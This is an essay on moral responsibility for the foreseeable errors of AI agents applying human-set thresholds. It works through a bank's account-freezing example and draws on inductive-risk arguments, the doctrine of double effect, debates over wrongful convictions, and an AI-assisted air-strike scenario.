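# Moral responsibility for the foreseeable errors of policies carried out by AI agents

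## How a threshold fixes an error rate, and what "responsible" can mean

People are morally responsible for what they have done when others may properly ask them to explain it, blame them for it or demand that they put it right. The standard examples are single acts with a single victim, such as a driver who looks at his phone and hits a cyclist. Policies fit these examples poorly, because someone who writes a rule for screening patients or stopping payments decides thousands of cases at once, and often knows roughly how many will go wrong but not which ones. Does choosing the error rate make that person responsible for each error?

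The question has become more pressing as organisations hand such rules to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own in individual cases, within a policy that people have set. The policy is the standing instruction for all the cases, and its most important part is often the threshold, the score or probability above which the agent acts. The threshold-setter is whoever chooses the threshold or knowingly leaves it in place. The agent produces a false positive when it acts on a case it should have left alone, and a false negative when it leaves alone a case it should have acted on.

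### A bank with two thresholds

An imaginary bank uses AI agents to review 1,000,000 accounts a year. The agents give each account a risk score and freeze every account that scores above a threshold, which a manager chooses. Fraudsters use 20,000 of the accounts, and the other 980,000 belong to honest people.

The manager can choose between two thresholds. At threshold A, the agents catch 90% of the fraudulent accounts and freeze 1% of the honest ones. Threshold B requires a higher score before the agents freeze an account, so they catch 70% of the fraudulent accounts and freeze 0.2% of the honest ones.

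| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts the agents freeze | 18,000 | 14,000 |
| Fraudulent accounts the agents miss | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Honest holders the agents freeze | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| Wrong freezes, as a share of honest holders | 1% | 0.2% |
| Wrong freezes, as a share of all freezes | 35% | 12% |
| Missed frauds, as a share of fraudulent accounts | 10% | 30% |
| All errors, as a share of all accounts | 1.2% | 0.8% |

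Everything in the table can be calculated from the threshold and the make-up of the customers. A manager who picks A therefore also picks roughly 9,800 wrong freezes a year, as long as the customers and the scoring stay the same, which they may not with AI agents. When the manager chooses, the people these freezes will affect are statistical victims, meaning that some such people will exist but nobody can yet name them.

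The error rate of threshold A depends on whom one counts. An error rate is the share of a stated group of cases that the agents decide wrongly, and the table gives four different rates for the same year at the same bank. The agents freeze 1% of honest holders, but 9,800 of the 27,800 freezes, or about 35%, are wrong. The second figure is much higher because honest holders outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so a small share of them makes up a large share of the freezes.

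Statisticians distinguish these two error rates. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a study of AI models that choose among listed options and attach a probability to the choice, Brom (2026) points out that the fraction of wrong answers among those a system acts on is a false discovery rate, which differs from the type I error rate of classical testing. At the bank, the type I error rate is 1% and the false discovery rate is 35%. The 1% is relevant to an honest customer who wonders how likely her account is to be frozen. The 35% is relevant to a clerk who takes a call from a customer with a frozen account, and he should not assume that the caller is a criminal. A press officer could truthfully defend the policy by citing the 1%, and a newspaper could truthfully attack it by citing the 35%.

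The overall figure in the last row is the least useful of the four, because a bank that froze nobody would still be right about 98% of its accounts. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, make the general point that when one class is rare and every error counts the same, labelling every case as the common class is often the right thing to do, and hard to beat. If that seems absurd for fraud, it must be because some errors matter more than others.

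### The cost rule

Suppose they do not. Write c_FP for how bad it is to freeze an honest holder and c_FN for how bad it is to miss a fraud, and let p be the probability that a given account is fraudulent. If correct decisions cost nothing, freezing the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because the freeze does harm only if the holder is honest. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Freezing is the cheaper course when

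(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

and solving for p gives the rule:

freeze when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The machine-learning literature usually takes this rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Doctors had a version earlier. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces the first formal derivations in medicine to papers by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to check whether a language model that has stated a probability then picks the right action. With costs of 10 for a needless action and 1 for a missed one, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. If the costs are swapped, it is 0.091.

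The rule can also be applied in reverse, since anyone who sets a threshold t on a probability acts as if c_FP / c_FN were t / (1 − t). A manager who tells the agents to freeze at 0.9 treats a wrong freeze as nine times as bad as a missed fraud. At 0.5 the two errors count the same. Very low thresholds, which are common in medicine, imply that a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. Dominitz and Manski mention an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year probability of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. By the formula, that threshold implies that a missed chance to treat is about 59 times as bad as a needless treatment. This ratio is rough because the guideline recommends only considering the drugs, but few people would have guessed it from the threshold.

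The rule works only if the score is a probability or the bank can convert it into one. A classifier can rank cases correctly and still give them badly exaggerated scores, as Elkan reports of one standard type, and a cutoff of 0.9 then doesn't have the nine-to-one meaning. Even an accurate probability describes a group. Of the accounts that score exactly 0.9, one in ten belongs to an honest person, and the bank can't tell from the score which ones those are.

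The rule also works the same way no matter whose costs go into it. Elkan notes that costs need not be money and may include wasted time or the severity of an illness, but his own example counts only a bank's gains and losses. Refusing a fraudulent card payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, even though the customer is then still about 96% likely to be honest. This calculation includes the harm to an honest customer only as the $20 their annoyance costs the bank, and a person stranded abroad without a working card loses more than that. Anyone who defends a threshold as "optimal" should explain what went into c_FP.

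### Reading values off a choice

Even if the manager never wrote down a cost for each error, the choice between A and B sets a limit on their relative cost. Moving from B to A freezes 7,840 more honest holders and stops 4,000 more frauds, which is 1.96 wrong freezes for each extra fraud stopped. If the manager picks A for its results, the bank must be counting one missed fraud as at least as bad as 1.96 wrong freezes. If the manager picks B for its results, the figure is at most 1.96. Brom uses the same method for systems that pass doubtful cases to a human, dividing the extra reviews under a stricter rule by the wrong actions it avoids, and notes that the result is exactly the cost ratio at which the two rules are equally good.

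This agrees with the formula. Threshold A freezes 11,840 accounts that B leaves alone, and 4,000 of them are fraudulent, so their average probability of fraud is about 0.34. With a ratio of 1.96, the cost rule gives a threshold of 1 / 2.96, also about 0.34. So if the scores rank accounts properly, a holder who only just crosses threshold A is at least about twice as likely to be honest as fraudulent. A manager who picks A is therefore freezing some people who are probably innocent. That can be the right policy, but it should be described that way.

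Inferring values from a threshold can also reveal a conflict with the values the manager states. Suppose the manager sincerely says that freezing an honest customer is nine times as bad as missing a fraud. Threshold A then does as much harm each year as 90,200 missed frauds, and B as much as 23,640. Freezing nobody would mean 20,000 missed frauds. On the manager's stated values, both settings are worse than switching the agents off, and the bank should either look for a much stricter threshold or find out what the manager really thinks.

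A threshold trades frozen accounts for stopped frauds whether or not the manager who chose it thought of it that way. The manager may have had a rule of thumb ("never more than 1% of good customers"), a target from head office or a regulator's letter, and no exchange rate in mind. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the implied exchange rate that the manager privately judged freezing an honest customer's account to be half as bad as missing a fraud. But 7,840 people still get their accounts frozen and 4,000 frauds are stopped, and a manager who had the table to hand cannot say that this was no part of the decision.

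Some people who set thresholds do state the error rate. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to pick out donated kidneys that are likely to go to waste if they are offered down the waiting list in the normal order. Offering such a kidney out of order may save it, but if the kidney would have been easy to place, doing so passes over patients with a better claim. The paper gives this unfair bypass half the weight of a wasted kidney, so a kidney stays in the normal order if its chance of early acceptance is at least two-thirds. On past records of the better-quality kidneys, the most accurate model correctly flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 that had been hard to place and wrongly flagged 1,870 of the 13,612 that had not. The wrong flags were 13.7% of the easily placed kidneys and about 36% of all flags. Because the paper states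 its weight, a surgeon who disagrees with it can say so and see what another weight would do, whereas the bank's customers have no stated weight to dispute.

### Rudner's argument

The weight comes from an ethical judgment about how bad a mistake would be, which better data cannot supply. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument for this, about science in general. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. Rudner says we would want a great deal of evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin, and rather less that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Even if the two hypotheses were equally probable,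 a mistake about the drug would do people more harm.

In the bank example, the hypothesis is that an account is fraudulent, and the threshold sets how sure is sure enough. The argument applies here almost unchanged, and philosophers of machine learning still rely on it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to a contest in predicting people's life outcomes, where overrating and underrating the predictions would each do harm in public policy. Brom, writing as a statistician, says that which error is worse "is not a statistical question" and that someone has to settle it with whoever is accountable for the process.

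Rudner also noticed that people choose the threshold by habit. He quotes a statistics textbook as saying that there is nothing sacred about the customary significance levels, which include 1% and 5%. But he wrongly takes the 5% level to mean that a researcher who uses it will be wrong once in every twenty times. That rate holds only among the cases where there was nothing to find. A busy manager could make the same mistake about the bank's threshold A, which works at the 1% level in this sense even though more than a third of its freezes are wrong.

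The best-known reply came three years later in Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), which denies the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey argues that they should instead assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave decisions to the people who have to make them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs a different degree of assurance from a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so a scientist who simply "accepts" that the batch is safe cannot serve them both. The scientist should give both of them the probability and let each weigh the stakes.

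Rudner had anticipated an objection like this and answered that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, though he admitted that his view faced difficulties that might be fatal to it. Steele later granted, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that critics of Rudner's argument had a point, but defended its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

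The outcome of this dispute hardly matters to the bank, because Jeffrey's reply moves the value judgement from the person who reports the probability to the person who acts on it, and at the bank that person is the manager. Jeffrey illustrates this with a skater on a frozen lake, who cannot arrange to fall in only part way if the ice breaks. An agent likewise either freezes the account or does not. The bank could add gentler steps, such as a phone call at a lower score, but each step needs its own threshold. Yamin and colleagues withheld one of the error costs from some of their test problems and trained models to respond by giving a probability, naming the missing cost and making no decision, which is how Jeffrey's scientist ought to behave. The manager cannot abstain in this way, because without a decision the agents freeze no accounts and 20,000 frauds go ahead.

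Jeffrey's reply is still good advice for the company that sells the bank its model. The same fraud probability might trigger a text message, a freeze or a report to the police, and no single cut-off suits all three.

### Thresholds that nobody chose

Vendors nevertheless ship cut-offs, and many thresholds in use do not have an author in the way A does. Three situations need separating, because the threshold-setter knows a very different amount in each.

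In the simplest case, the manager has the table of outcomes, compares A with B and picks one. By choosing the threshold, the manager more or less chooses the error rate too.

The bank may instead buy a model with the threshold already set, say at 0.5, and the manager may leave it there. That default is not neutral, because by the formula it treats a wrong freeze as exactly as bad as a missed fraud. Elkan, like Ling and Sheng, describes 0.5 as the threshold standard classifiers use when no one has specified that some errors are worse than others. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, follows the philosopher Koray Karaca in arguing that a modeller who ignores how bad different errors are during training has assigned them all the same value. Dominitz and Manski find that conventional thresholds are common, including in clinical guidelines, and warn that they may not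 perform well. A manager who knows about the default and could change it is still the threshold-setter, and its being the default does not justify keeping it.

In the third and worst situation, the bank runs the agents and nobody counts the errors. This can happen more easily than it sounds, because the bank learns of a wrong freeze only when the account holder complains and someone records the complaint, and it may never learn of a missed fraud. If the threshold happens to match A's, 9,800 honest people a year still have their accounts frozen, just as they would if the manager had read the table and approved A.

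Measuring an error rate once does not guarantee that it will hold. Brom tested a natural way of setting a threshold, which is to take the lowest cut that reaches a target accuracy on a sample of past cases. In an exploratory analysis, thresholds set this way missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. Thresholds calibrated on English text to reach 95% accuracy did so in only 8 of 51 other language settings. The tests covered two models on routine sorting tasks, so the figures will not transfer to fraud, but they show how agents can run at a different error rate from the one their manager measured.

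### Four things "responsible" can mean

Suppose the agents at threshold A freeze an honest woman's account on the day her rent is due. People who disagree about whether the manager is responsible often mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these meanings with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. One of them is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a job. Setting the threshold is one of the manager's duties, which is why the question is about the manager at all. Four other senses matter when looking back at a harm.

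*Causal responsibility* means only that someone or something was a cause of the outcome. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to bring the outcome about, so a freeze can have many causes. If the woman's score lies between the two thresholds, the manager's choice of A over B is a cause of her freeze. The agent's action and the odd-looking transfer that raised her score are also causes.

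*Answerability* means that others can legitimately ask someone to explain and justify what happened, whether or not that person did wrong. The woman can ask why the bank accepts a 1% rate of wrong freezes when 0.2% was available. The manager owes her a reply even if the bank's choice turns out to be justified.

*Blameworthiness* means deserving censure or resentment. The manager would deserve the woman's anger, for example, if they had seen both columns of the table and chosen A to hit a fraud target that carried a bonus, without considering the honest holders.

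*Liability to repair* means owing a remedy, whether or not one is to blame. The bank may owe her the late fee on her rent even if A was the best threshold anyone could have chosen. The law has long included such remedies. Porter and colleagues point to strict product liability and vicarious liability, where an employer pays for an employee's wrong.

Porter and colleagues hold that people are answerable only for outcomes they helped to cause (their term for answerability is "attributability"), and to blame only for outcomes they are answerable for. Blame also requires a failure to meet some duty or standard of care. A manager who did nothing wrong can therefore still be asked to give reasons, and showing that the manager's choice was a cause does not prove wrongdoing. On this account, the AI agents themselves can be only causally responsible. They cannot bear legal responsibility, because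 no legal system treats them as persons, or moral responsibility, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Even someone who doubts the claim about choice can accept that a customer whose account is frozen gains nothing by resenting a scoring model.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for a person to deserve blame for a harm they caused. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) traces both to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person had control over the action. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, requires that the person understood well enough what they were doing and what would probably come of it. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless they lost control through recklessness or were ignorant through negligence.

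The proviso about negligence covers the bank that never counted its errors. Its manager did not know the error rate, but that ignorance is no excuse, because finding out was part of the job and required only checking a sample of frozen accounts to see how many holders were honest. A manager who inherited the vendor's threshold of 0.5 and never asked how it affected honest customers is in much the same position, though perhaps slightly less blameworthy if the vendor gave assurances that a reasonable person would have believed.

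Habli and colleagues think that AI weakens both conditions. Their example is a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor at the bedside does not control how the system reaches its recommendation and often cannot see the reasons for it. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, including the developers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for the system's decisions. The bank manager's position is almost the reverse of the doctor's. The doctor sees the patient but not the system's overall record, while the manager never meets a customer but has the overall record and can change it in an afternoon by moving one number.

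So whether the manager meets the conditions depends on which act we are judging. If the act is adopting a policy that freezes the accounts of about 9,800 honest people a year, the manager clearly had both control and knowledge. The remaining questions are whether the manager intended those freezes or only foresaw them, and whether helping to stop fraud justified them. If the act is freezing this woman's account on the day her rent was due, the manager had never heard of her, and the bank had no way to distinguish her from the other account holders with the same score.

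## Whether the errors are intended, foreseen or mistakes

A manager who picks threshold A expects the agents to freeze the accounts of about 9,800 honest people a year, but nobody at the bank wants that to happen. Philosophers distinguish harm that a person intends, as a goal or as a means to one, from harm that the person only foresees, and many of them think intended harm is much harder to justify. The manager could use this distinction to excuse the wrong freezes as side effects, meaning that the bank knew they would happen but was after something else. The manager could also call them mistakes, since the bank meant to freeze fraudsters. That is a different excuse, because someone who pleads a mistake claims to have done what they set out to do but with the facts wrong.

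### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect turns the contrast between intending and foreseeing into a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Later Catholic writers expanded the idea into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if

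- the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent,
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one,
- the good effect does not come about by means of the bad one, and
- the person has a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect.

The usual illustration is a pair of bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and expects his bombs to kill nearby civilians. Under the doctrine, terror bombing is wrong and tactical bombing can be permissible, even if both raids are certain to kill the same number of people. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the plan would fail if the harm did not occur. If every civilian had left town the night before, the terror bomber's raid would be pointless, but the tactical bomber's would work just as well.

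The manager can easily meet most of these conditions. It is acceptable for a bank to freeze a suspicious account. If the agents froze no honest accounts, they would still stop the same 18,000 frauds, and the bank would get fewer complaints. So the manager does not intend the wrong freezes. The wrong freezes are also not a means to the good effect, because only the correct freezes stop fraud.

A badly designed target can change this. If head office pays the manager a bonus for freezing at least 25,000 accounts a year, but fraudsters use only 20,000, the manager can earn it only if the agents freeze at least 5,000 accounts belonging to honest people. The manager may never think about those people, but the plan to earn the bonus depends on freezing their accounts. Any organisation that sets a quota for arrests or blocked payments should check that there are enough real cases to fill it.

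The condition of having a serious enough reason is harder to meet. Threshold A causes 0.54 wrong freezes for every fraud it stops when compared with doing nothing, which may sound tolerable, but 1.96 for each extra fraud it stops when compared with threshold B. A manager who compares A only with doing nothing hides the second figure. The Stanford entry suggests an explicit further condition that would prevent this, namely that people try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives.

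Meeting all the conditions would show that the policy was permissible, but the manager could still be responsible for the wrong freezes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise warns that calling civilian deaths a foreseen side effect does not prove that the bombers were not responsible for them. The manager still owes an explanation to the woman who could not pay her rent.

### Wrong freezes, missed frauds and bystanders

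The bank aimed at the woman's account, whereas the tactical bomber never aimed at the civilians he killed. A closer comparison is a pilot who bombs a school because he believes it is a barracks. He means to destroy that building and kill the people inside. He can't call their deaths a side effect, because he would think the mission had failed if they all survived. His only excuse is that he had the facts wrong, and it is a good excuse only if he took care to check.

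The pilot's excuse is the false belief that there are soldiers in the building. The manager does not quite have that excuse, because the manager has no false belief. The manager has never heard of the woman and correctly believes that about 35% of the people whose accounts the agents freeze are honest. Even the woman's score may accurately describe accounts like hers.

A lower threshold therefore makes a wrong freeze look less like a mistake of fact and more like a harm the bank has accepted. A bank that freezes an account at a 99% probability of fraud can say it believed the holder was a fraudster. Close to threshold A, the agents freeze the account even though the holder is probably honest according to the bank's own scores.

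Missed frauds have a different structure, and so do harms to bystanders, such as a fraudster's daughter whose rent comes out of his account.

| | Wrong freeze | Missed fraud | Harm to a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | An honest account holder | The fraudster's victim | Someone who relies on a frozen account |
| What the bank does to them | Deliberately locks them out of their money | Nothing | Nothing directly |
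| Would the plan fail without the harm? | No | No | No |
| Natural excuse | "We took you for a fraudster" | "Someone else did it" | "We were not aiming at you" |
| Would perfect accuracy prevent it? | Yes | Yes | No |

When the agents miss a fraud, a criminal does the harm and the bank fails to prevent it. Double effect is about harm that people cause, and the distinction between causing harm and allowing it is separate. Many people think that allowing harm is easier to justify, which might make 6,000 missed frauds at threshold B easier to defend than the same number of wrong freezes. But this defence is weak for the bank because it has undertaken to look after its customers' money, much as a lifeguard has undertaken to protect swimmers.

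Such distinctions may matter even less for governments. *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* (2007) argues that neither the difference between intending and foreseeing nor the difference between doing and allowing has any moral weight of its own when a state acts. In *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007), David Enoch imagines someone who knows how many people will die under each option and then asks how many of them he himself would be killing. Enoch thinks the question is out of place, particularly when the state is deciding. If he is right, a tax authority that used AI agents to freeze accounts could not give less weight to the frauds it missed merely because criminals committed them.

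The bank's error rates don't include the harm to the fraudster's daughter, because the agents were right to freeze her father's account. People often accept harm of this kind. *Innocents Lost* (2009) gives the example of prisons that admit families only during visiting hours. At other times the prison deliberately keeps an innocent wife from seeing her husband, yet hardly anyone thinks the policy unjust. The article argues that the reasoning many philosophers use against punishing the innocent would also imply that visiting hours are wrong, and concludes that they should rely on it less. Even if the bank's system were perfectly accurate, it would still hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

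### How finely an intention can be described

Asking whether the plan would fail without the harm works only if everyone agrees on what the harm is. Suppose someone shoves a soldier onto a live grenade to protect the others nearby. He could say that he needed the soldier's body to absorb the blast but did not need the soldier to die, so his plan would still have worked if the soldier had miraculously survived. Shelly Kagan, who gives this example, thinks we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what a person intends that it seems like cheating to call them unintended, but philosophers have not agreed on a rule for when a harm is close enough.

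The manager can use the same trick and say, "I intended the agents to freeze accounts that score above the threshold, and I never intended them to freeze honest people's accounts." The woman can reply that her account scored above the threshold, so the manager did intend the agents to freeze it. Both of them describe the policy accurately. The harm to her is also closely connected to the freeze, because the purpose of a freeze is to stop the holder from using the money.

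In 1989 Warren Quinn proposed a revision that makes the exact description matter less. He called it direct agency when an agent harms people by "deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose", even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. The man who shoves the soldier is a clear case of direct agency. Agency is indirect when the agent does not intend to involve the victims for his purpose, or when the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm.

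By this standard a wrong freeze looks direct, because the bank deliberately does something to the account holder in order to stop fraud, and that very thing harms her. Quinn's definition depends on what the agent is trying to do, so it applies even though freezing an honest person's account does nothing to stop fraud. It also makes little difference that the manager did not have her in mind. A man who shoots whoever comes through a door harms his victim directly, even though he has nobody in particular in mind.

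Quinn thought that direct harm could be justified, but only by a larger benefit than the same harm done indirectly would need. If he is right, the manager should count a wrong freeze as worse than an equal hardship to a bystander, and the threshold formula should give a false positive more weight than it would for the inconvenience alone.

The manager might instead say that the bank intends only to put honest customers at risk of a freeze. Similarly, surgeons who perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die do not intend to kill the patient. But the Stanford entry argues that they do intend to impose a risk of death, because the risky operation is their means of saving the patient. Imposing that risk is easy to justify when the patient faces a greater one without the operation. An honest customer gets some protection from fraud in return for the risk of a freeze, but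 the bank would have to show that the exchange is good for her.

Joshua Knobe's research in the 2000s found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Gilbert Harman had noticed this pattern in 1976, and it is now often called the Knobe effect. The Stanford entry illustrates it with a runaway trolley. If a bystander diverts the trolley onto one worker to save five others, people tend to call the worker's death a side effect. If the bystander does so to save a rare wildflower, people are more inclined to say that the bystander intended the death, although it is no more useful for saving the flower than for saving the five.

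On one reading, Knobe's findings show that the ordinary notion of intentional harm already includes some foreseen harm, so the manager is wrong to think the distinction protects them from blame. The findings also create a problem for anyone who uses double effect to judge whether a harm was wrong. If people call a harm intentional because they already think it was wrong, it is circular for them to argue that it was wrong because it was intentional. Enoch suspects that people often do something similar with governments, deciding whether a state is responsible before they say what it intended.

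The findings cast more doubt on people's snap descriptions than on the distinction itself. We don't have to decide whether the bystander acted wrongly to work out that saving the wildflower does not require the worker's death. The same goes for the bank. A newspaper hostile to the policy may report that the bank "intentionally" freezes honest customers' accounts, and the quickest way to test that claim is to ask whether the bank would gain anything from those freezes.

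Some people reject the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that for moral purposes we should treat everything we foresee as intended, because doing otherwise would evade responsibility. Criminal law sometimes comes close to this. A man who fires into a crowd because he enjoys the sound of the shot can be guilty of murder if he was practically certain that someone would die.

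T. M. Scanlon's position is more useful for judging the manager. According to the Stanford entry, he and others hold that a person's intentions do not make an otherwise permissible act wrong, though they can show what was wrong with how the person decided. If two managers choose threshold A, one after carefully comparing the harms and the other to get a bonus, the choice is permissible for both or for neither. But the customers have more reason to resent the manager who wanted the bonus.

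### Courts that convict the innocent

Philosophers of punishment have argued about a similar problem since at least the 1970s. Retributivists hold that the state may punish only people who deserve it. A standard objection to their utilitarian opponents is that they seem forced to approve of a sheriff who frames an innocent man to stop a series of lynchings, if the lie saves enough lives. John Rawls invented the word "telishment" for an institution that would let officials condemn innocent people whenever they thought it best for society.

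The objection can be turned against retributivists, as George Schedler did in *Can Retributivists Support Legal Punishment?* (1980). Every real system of courts convicts some innocent people. *Innocents Lost* cites an estimate of more than ten thousand a year in the United States alone. Anyone who supports the courts knows that this will happen, so a retributivist who supports them seems to accept the punishment of the innocent for the sake of a greater good. The argument depends on three claims:

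- It is always wrong to punish an innocent person, however much good comes of it.
- Courts will punish some innocent people, and their supporters know this.
- Knowingly bringing about the punishment of innocent people is as bad as intending it.

Since nobody denies that courts make mistakes, the replies dispute either the absolute ban or the claim that knowingly causing a bad result is as bad as intending it. Schedler conceded that officials who practise telishment "directly intend an objectionable result", while ordinary officials only know that their actions will have one. *Innocents Lost* objects that he then ignored this difference, which is the one that matters under the doctrine of double effect.

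Larry Alexander in 1983 and R. A. Duff in 2000 both replied that states take reasonable precautions against convicting the innocent. Duff's *In Defence of One Type of Retributivism* answers Mirko Bagaric and Kumar Amarasekara, who had revived the objection. Duff accepts that the reply needs some version of double effect. He contrasts punishing a man whom the authorities know to be innocent with punishing a man who is in fact innocent, but whose guilt the prosecution proved under procedures with reasonable safeguards. In the second case the court tries to do justice and fails. Duff adds that a retributivist is ready to admit such mistakes and make reparation for them, whereas officials who had framed someone would presumably try to keep it secret.

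Duff's reply gives whoever sets the threshold a conditional defence. It would cover a bank that investigates complaints quickly, unfreezes accounts and pays for the damage, but not one without a working phone line for customers whose accounts are frozen. The defence also weakens as the threshold drops, because a court that convicted people who were probably innocent could hardly claim to be trying to do justice. A bank doesn't need as much certainty as a criminal court, since a freeze is usually temporary and isn't meant as a punishment, but it can't call its errors "mistakes" as though it applied a court's standards.

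Retributivists also disagree about whether the ban forbids only punishing people known to be innocent, or forbids punishing anyone not known to be guilty. Only the second rule forbids punishment when the court is unsure. Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, finds that many retributivists hold this stricter rule. On his account, they care much more about what a court does to each defendant than about how many innocent people the system convicts. He thinks this is an awkward result. He describes a model by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow in which a higher standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful convictions, because more people then do innocent things that look suspicious.

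A judge can follow a rule that permits mistakes as long as she is sure in each case, because she can look at the defendant and ask herself whether she is sure. The rule gives no guidance to the manager, who knows only the overall numbers. Byas discusses a related problem for theories on which legislatures aim at good consequences while courts attend to desert. He argues that these theories do not escape the objection about punishing the innocent, because one can construct cases in which the legislature commits the same kind of wrong. By the same reasoning, a manager cannot avoid the problem by leaving every individual case to the agents.

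A more recent exchange begins with Kolber's *Punishment and Moral Risk* (2018), which argues that retributivists are too uncertain to punish anyone. They must believe that the defendant did it, that people have free will, that the sentence is proportionate, and several other things. Even if they are 95% sure of each of nine independent claims like these, they can be only 63% sure of all nine, which is well short of the certainty they demand from a jury.

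In *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, Atiq (2018) replies by narrowing the absolute ban. The narrower ban forbids people to intentionally or knowingly harm someone they have identified as undeserving. If they know only that a policy will cause undeserved harm to some unidentified people, that harm counts against the policy, but they may weigh it against benefits such as preventing crime. Atiq argues that the ban concerns people's attitude towards those they harm, and that punishing someone who may deserve it does not show the same disregard as punishing someone who certainly does not.

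Kolber responded by imagining a policy that would save a million lives a year but send 100 more innocent people to prison for life. He asked whether a retributivist would have to cover her ears if someone offered to read out the 100 names, so that she could go on supporting the policy. Atiq agrees that this would be absurd. He says that ignorance makes a difference only if the information is really unavailable, and admits that it is hard to say when people are responsible for their own ignorance. If a clerk at the bank could spot most of the honest customers by spending ten minutes on each file, a manager who forbids the clerks to look is in much the same position as the retributivist who covers her ears.

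Enoch's argument about states supports the opposite conclusion. If the difference between intending and foreseeing doesn't matter in itself when the state acts, then Schedler was right to ignore it, and retributivists must give up either the courts or the absolute ban. One natural response is to stop treating the ban as absolute, and most people who support real courts have in effect already done so. Even so, Duff's contrast still describes a difference in how officials treat people, since a court that tests the evidence and corrects its errors treats defendants better than a sheriff who frames them. But the contrast cannot show that any particular number of wrongful convictions is acceptable.

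### What due care costs

In his 1977 account of war, Michael Walzer made the demand for precautions stricter, arguing that people who cause foreseen harm must be willing to take extra risks themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. The tactical bomber must do more than regret the civilian deaths. He may have to fly lower to aim better, even though the enemy is then more likely to shoot him down. The international rules of war similarly require armies to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and, unless circumstances do not permit it, to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them. The Stanford entry remarks that philosophers who discuss the tactical bomber never mention a duty to warn anyone.

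The bank cannot easily warn people in advance, because it would also warn the fraudsters. But it could place a one-hour hold on an account and call the holder before deciding whether to freeze it. At fifteen minutes each, calls to the holders of all 11,840 accounts with scores between the two thresholds would take 2,960 hours, which is less than two years' work for one full-time clerk. A manager who rejects this as too expensive should find it hard to claim that the bank deeply regrets the wrong freezes.

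Switching from A to B would also reduce the harm to honest customers, but it meets Walzer's demand less well. The bomber who flies lower takes the risk himself. A manager who switches to B spares honest customers but leaves more people to be defrauded, and the bank gives up nothing unless it reimburses them. Paying for clerks, quick appeals and emergency access to rent money puts the cost on the bank, where it seems to belong under Walzer's principle.

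Walzer's demand does not specify how much precaution is enough. Someone can always propose another check, and a bank that investigated every account for a week before freezing it would stop very little fraud. But whoever sets the threshold can at least keep a record of the precautions the organisation considered, what each would have cost and how many wrong freezes it would have prevented. Without that record, it is difficult to tell whether the bank could not avoid a harm or did not want to pay to avoid it.

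### Mistaken targets and bystanders in the same strike

At the bank, wrong freezes and harm to bystanders mostly happen in separate cases, but in war a single strike can both hit the wrong person and kill bystanders. Suppose an army uses AI agents to select 1,000 people for air strikes. The commander knows that about 10% of them are not combatants, and a standing rule permits any strike that is likely to kill no more than five bystanders. If the strikes kill two bystanders each on average, the army kills about 100 people it mistook for combatants and 2,000 people who were near a target.

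The 100 people wrongly selected are like the children in the school, because the army meant to kill them. Its only excuse is that it had the wrong people, which is a weak excuse from a commander who expected one selection in ten to be wrong. About 1,800 of the bystanders died near real combatants, as the tactical bomber's victims did. The other 200 died near someone who was not a combatant, so the army accepted their deaths in exchange for a military gain that it did not get.

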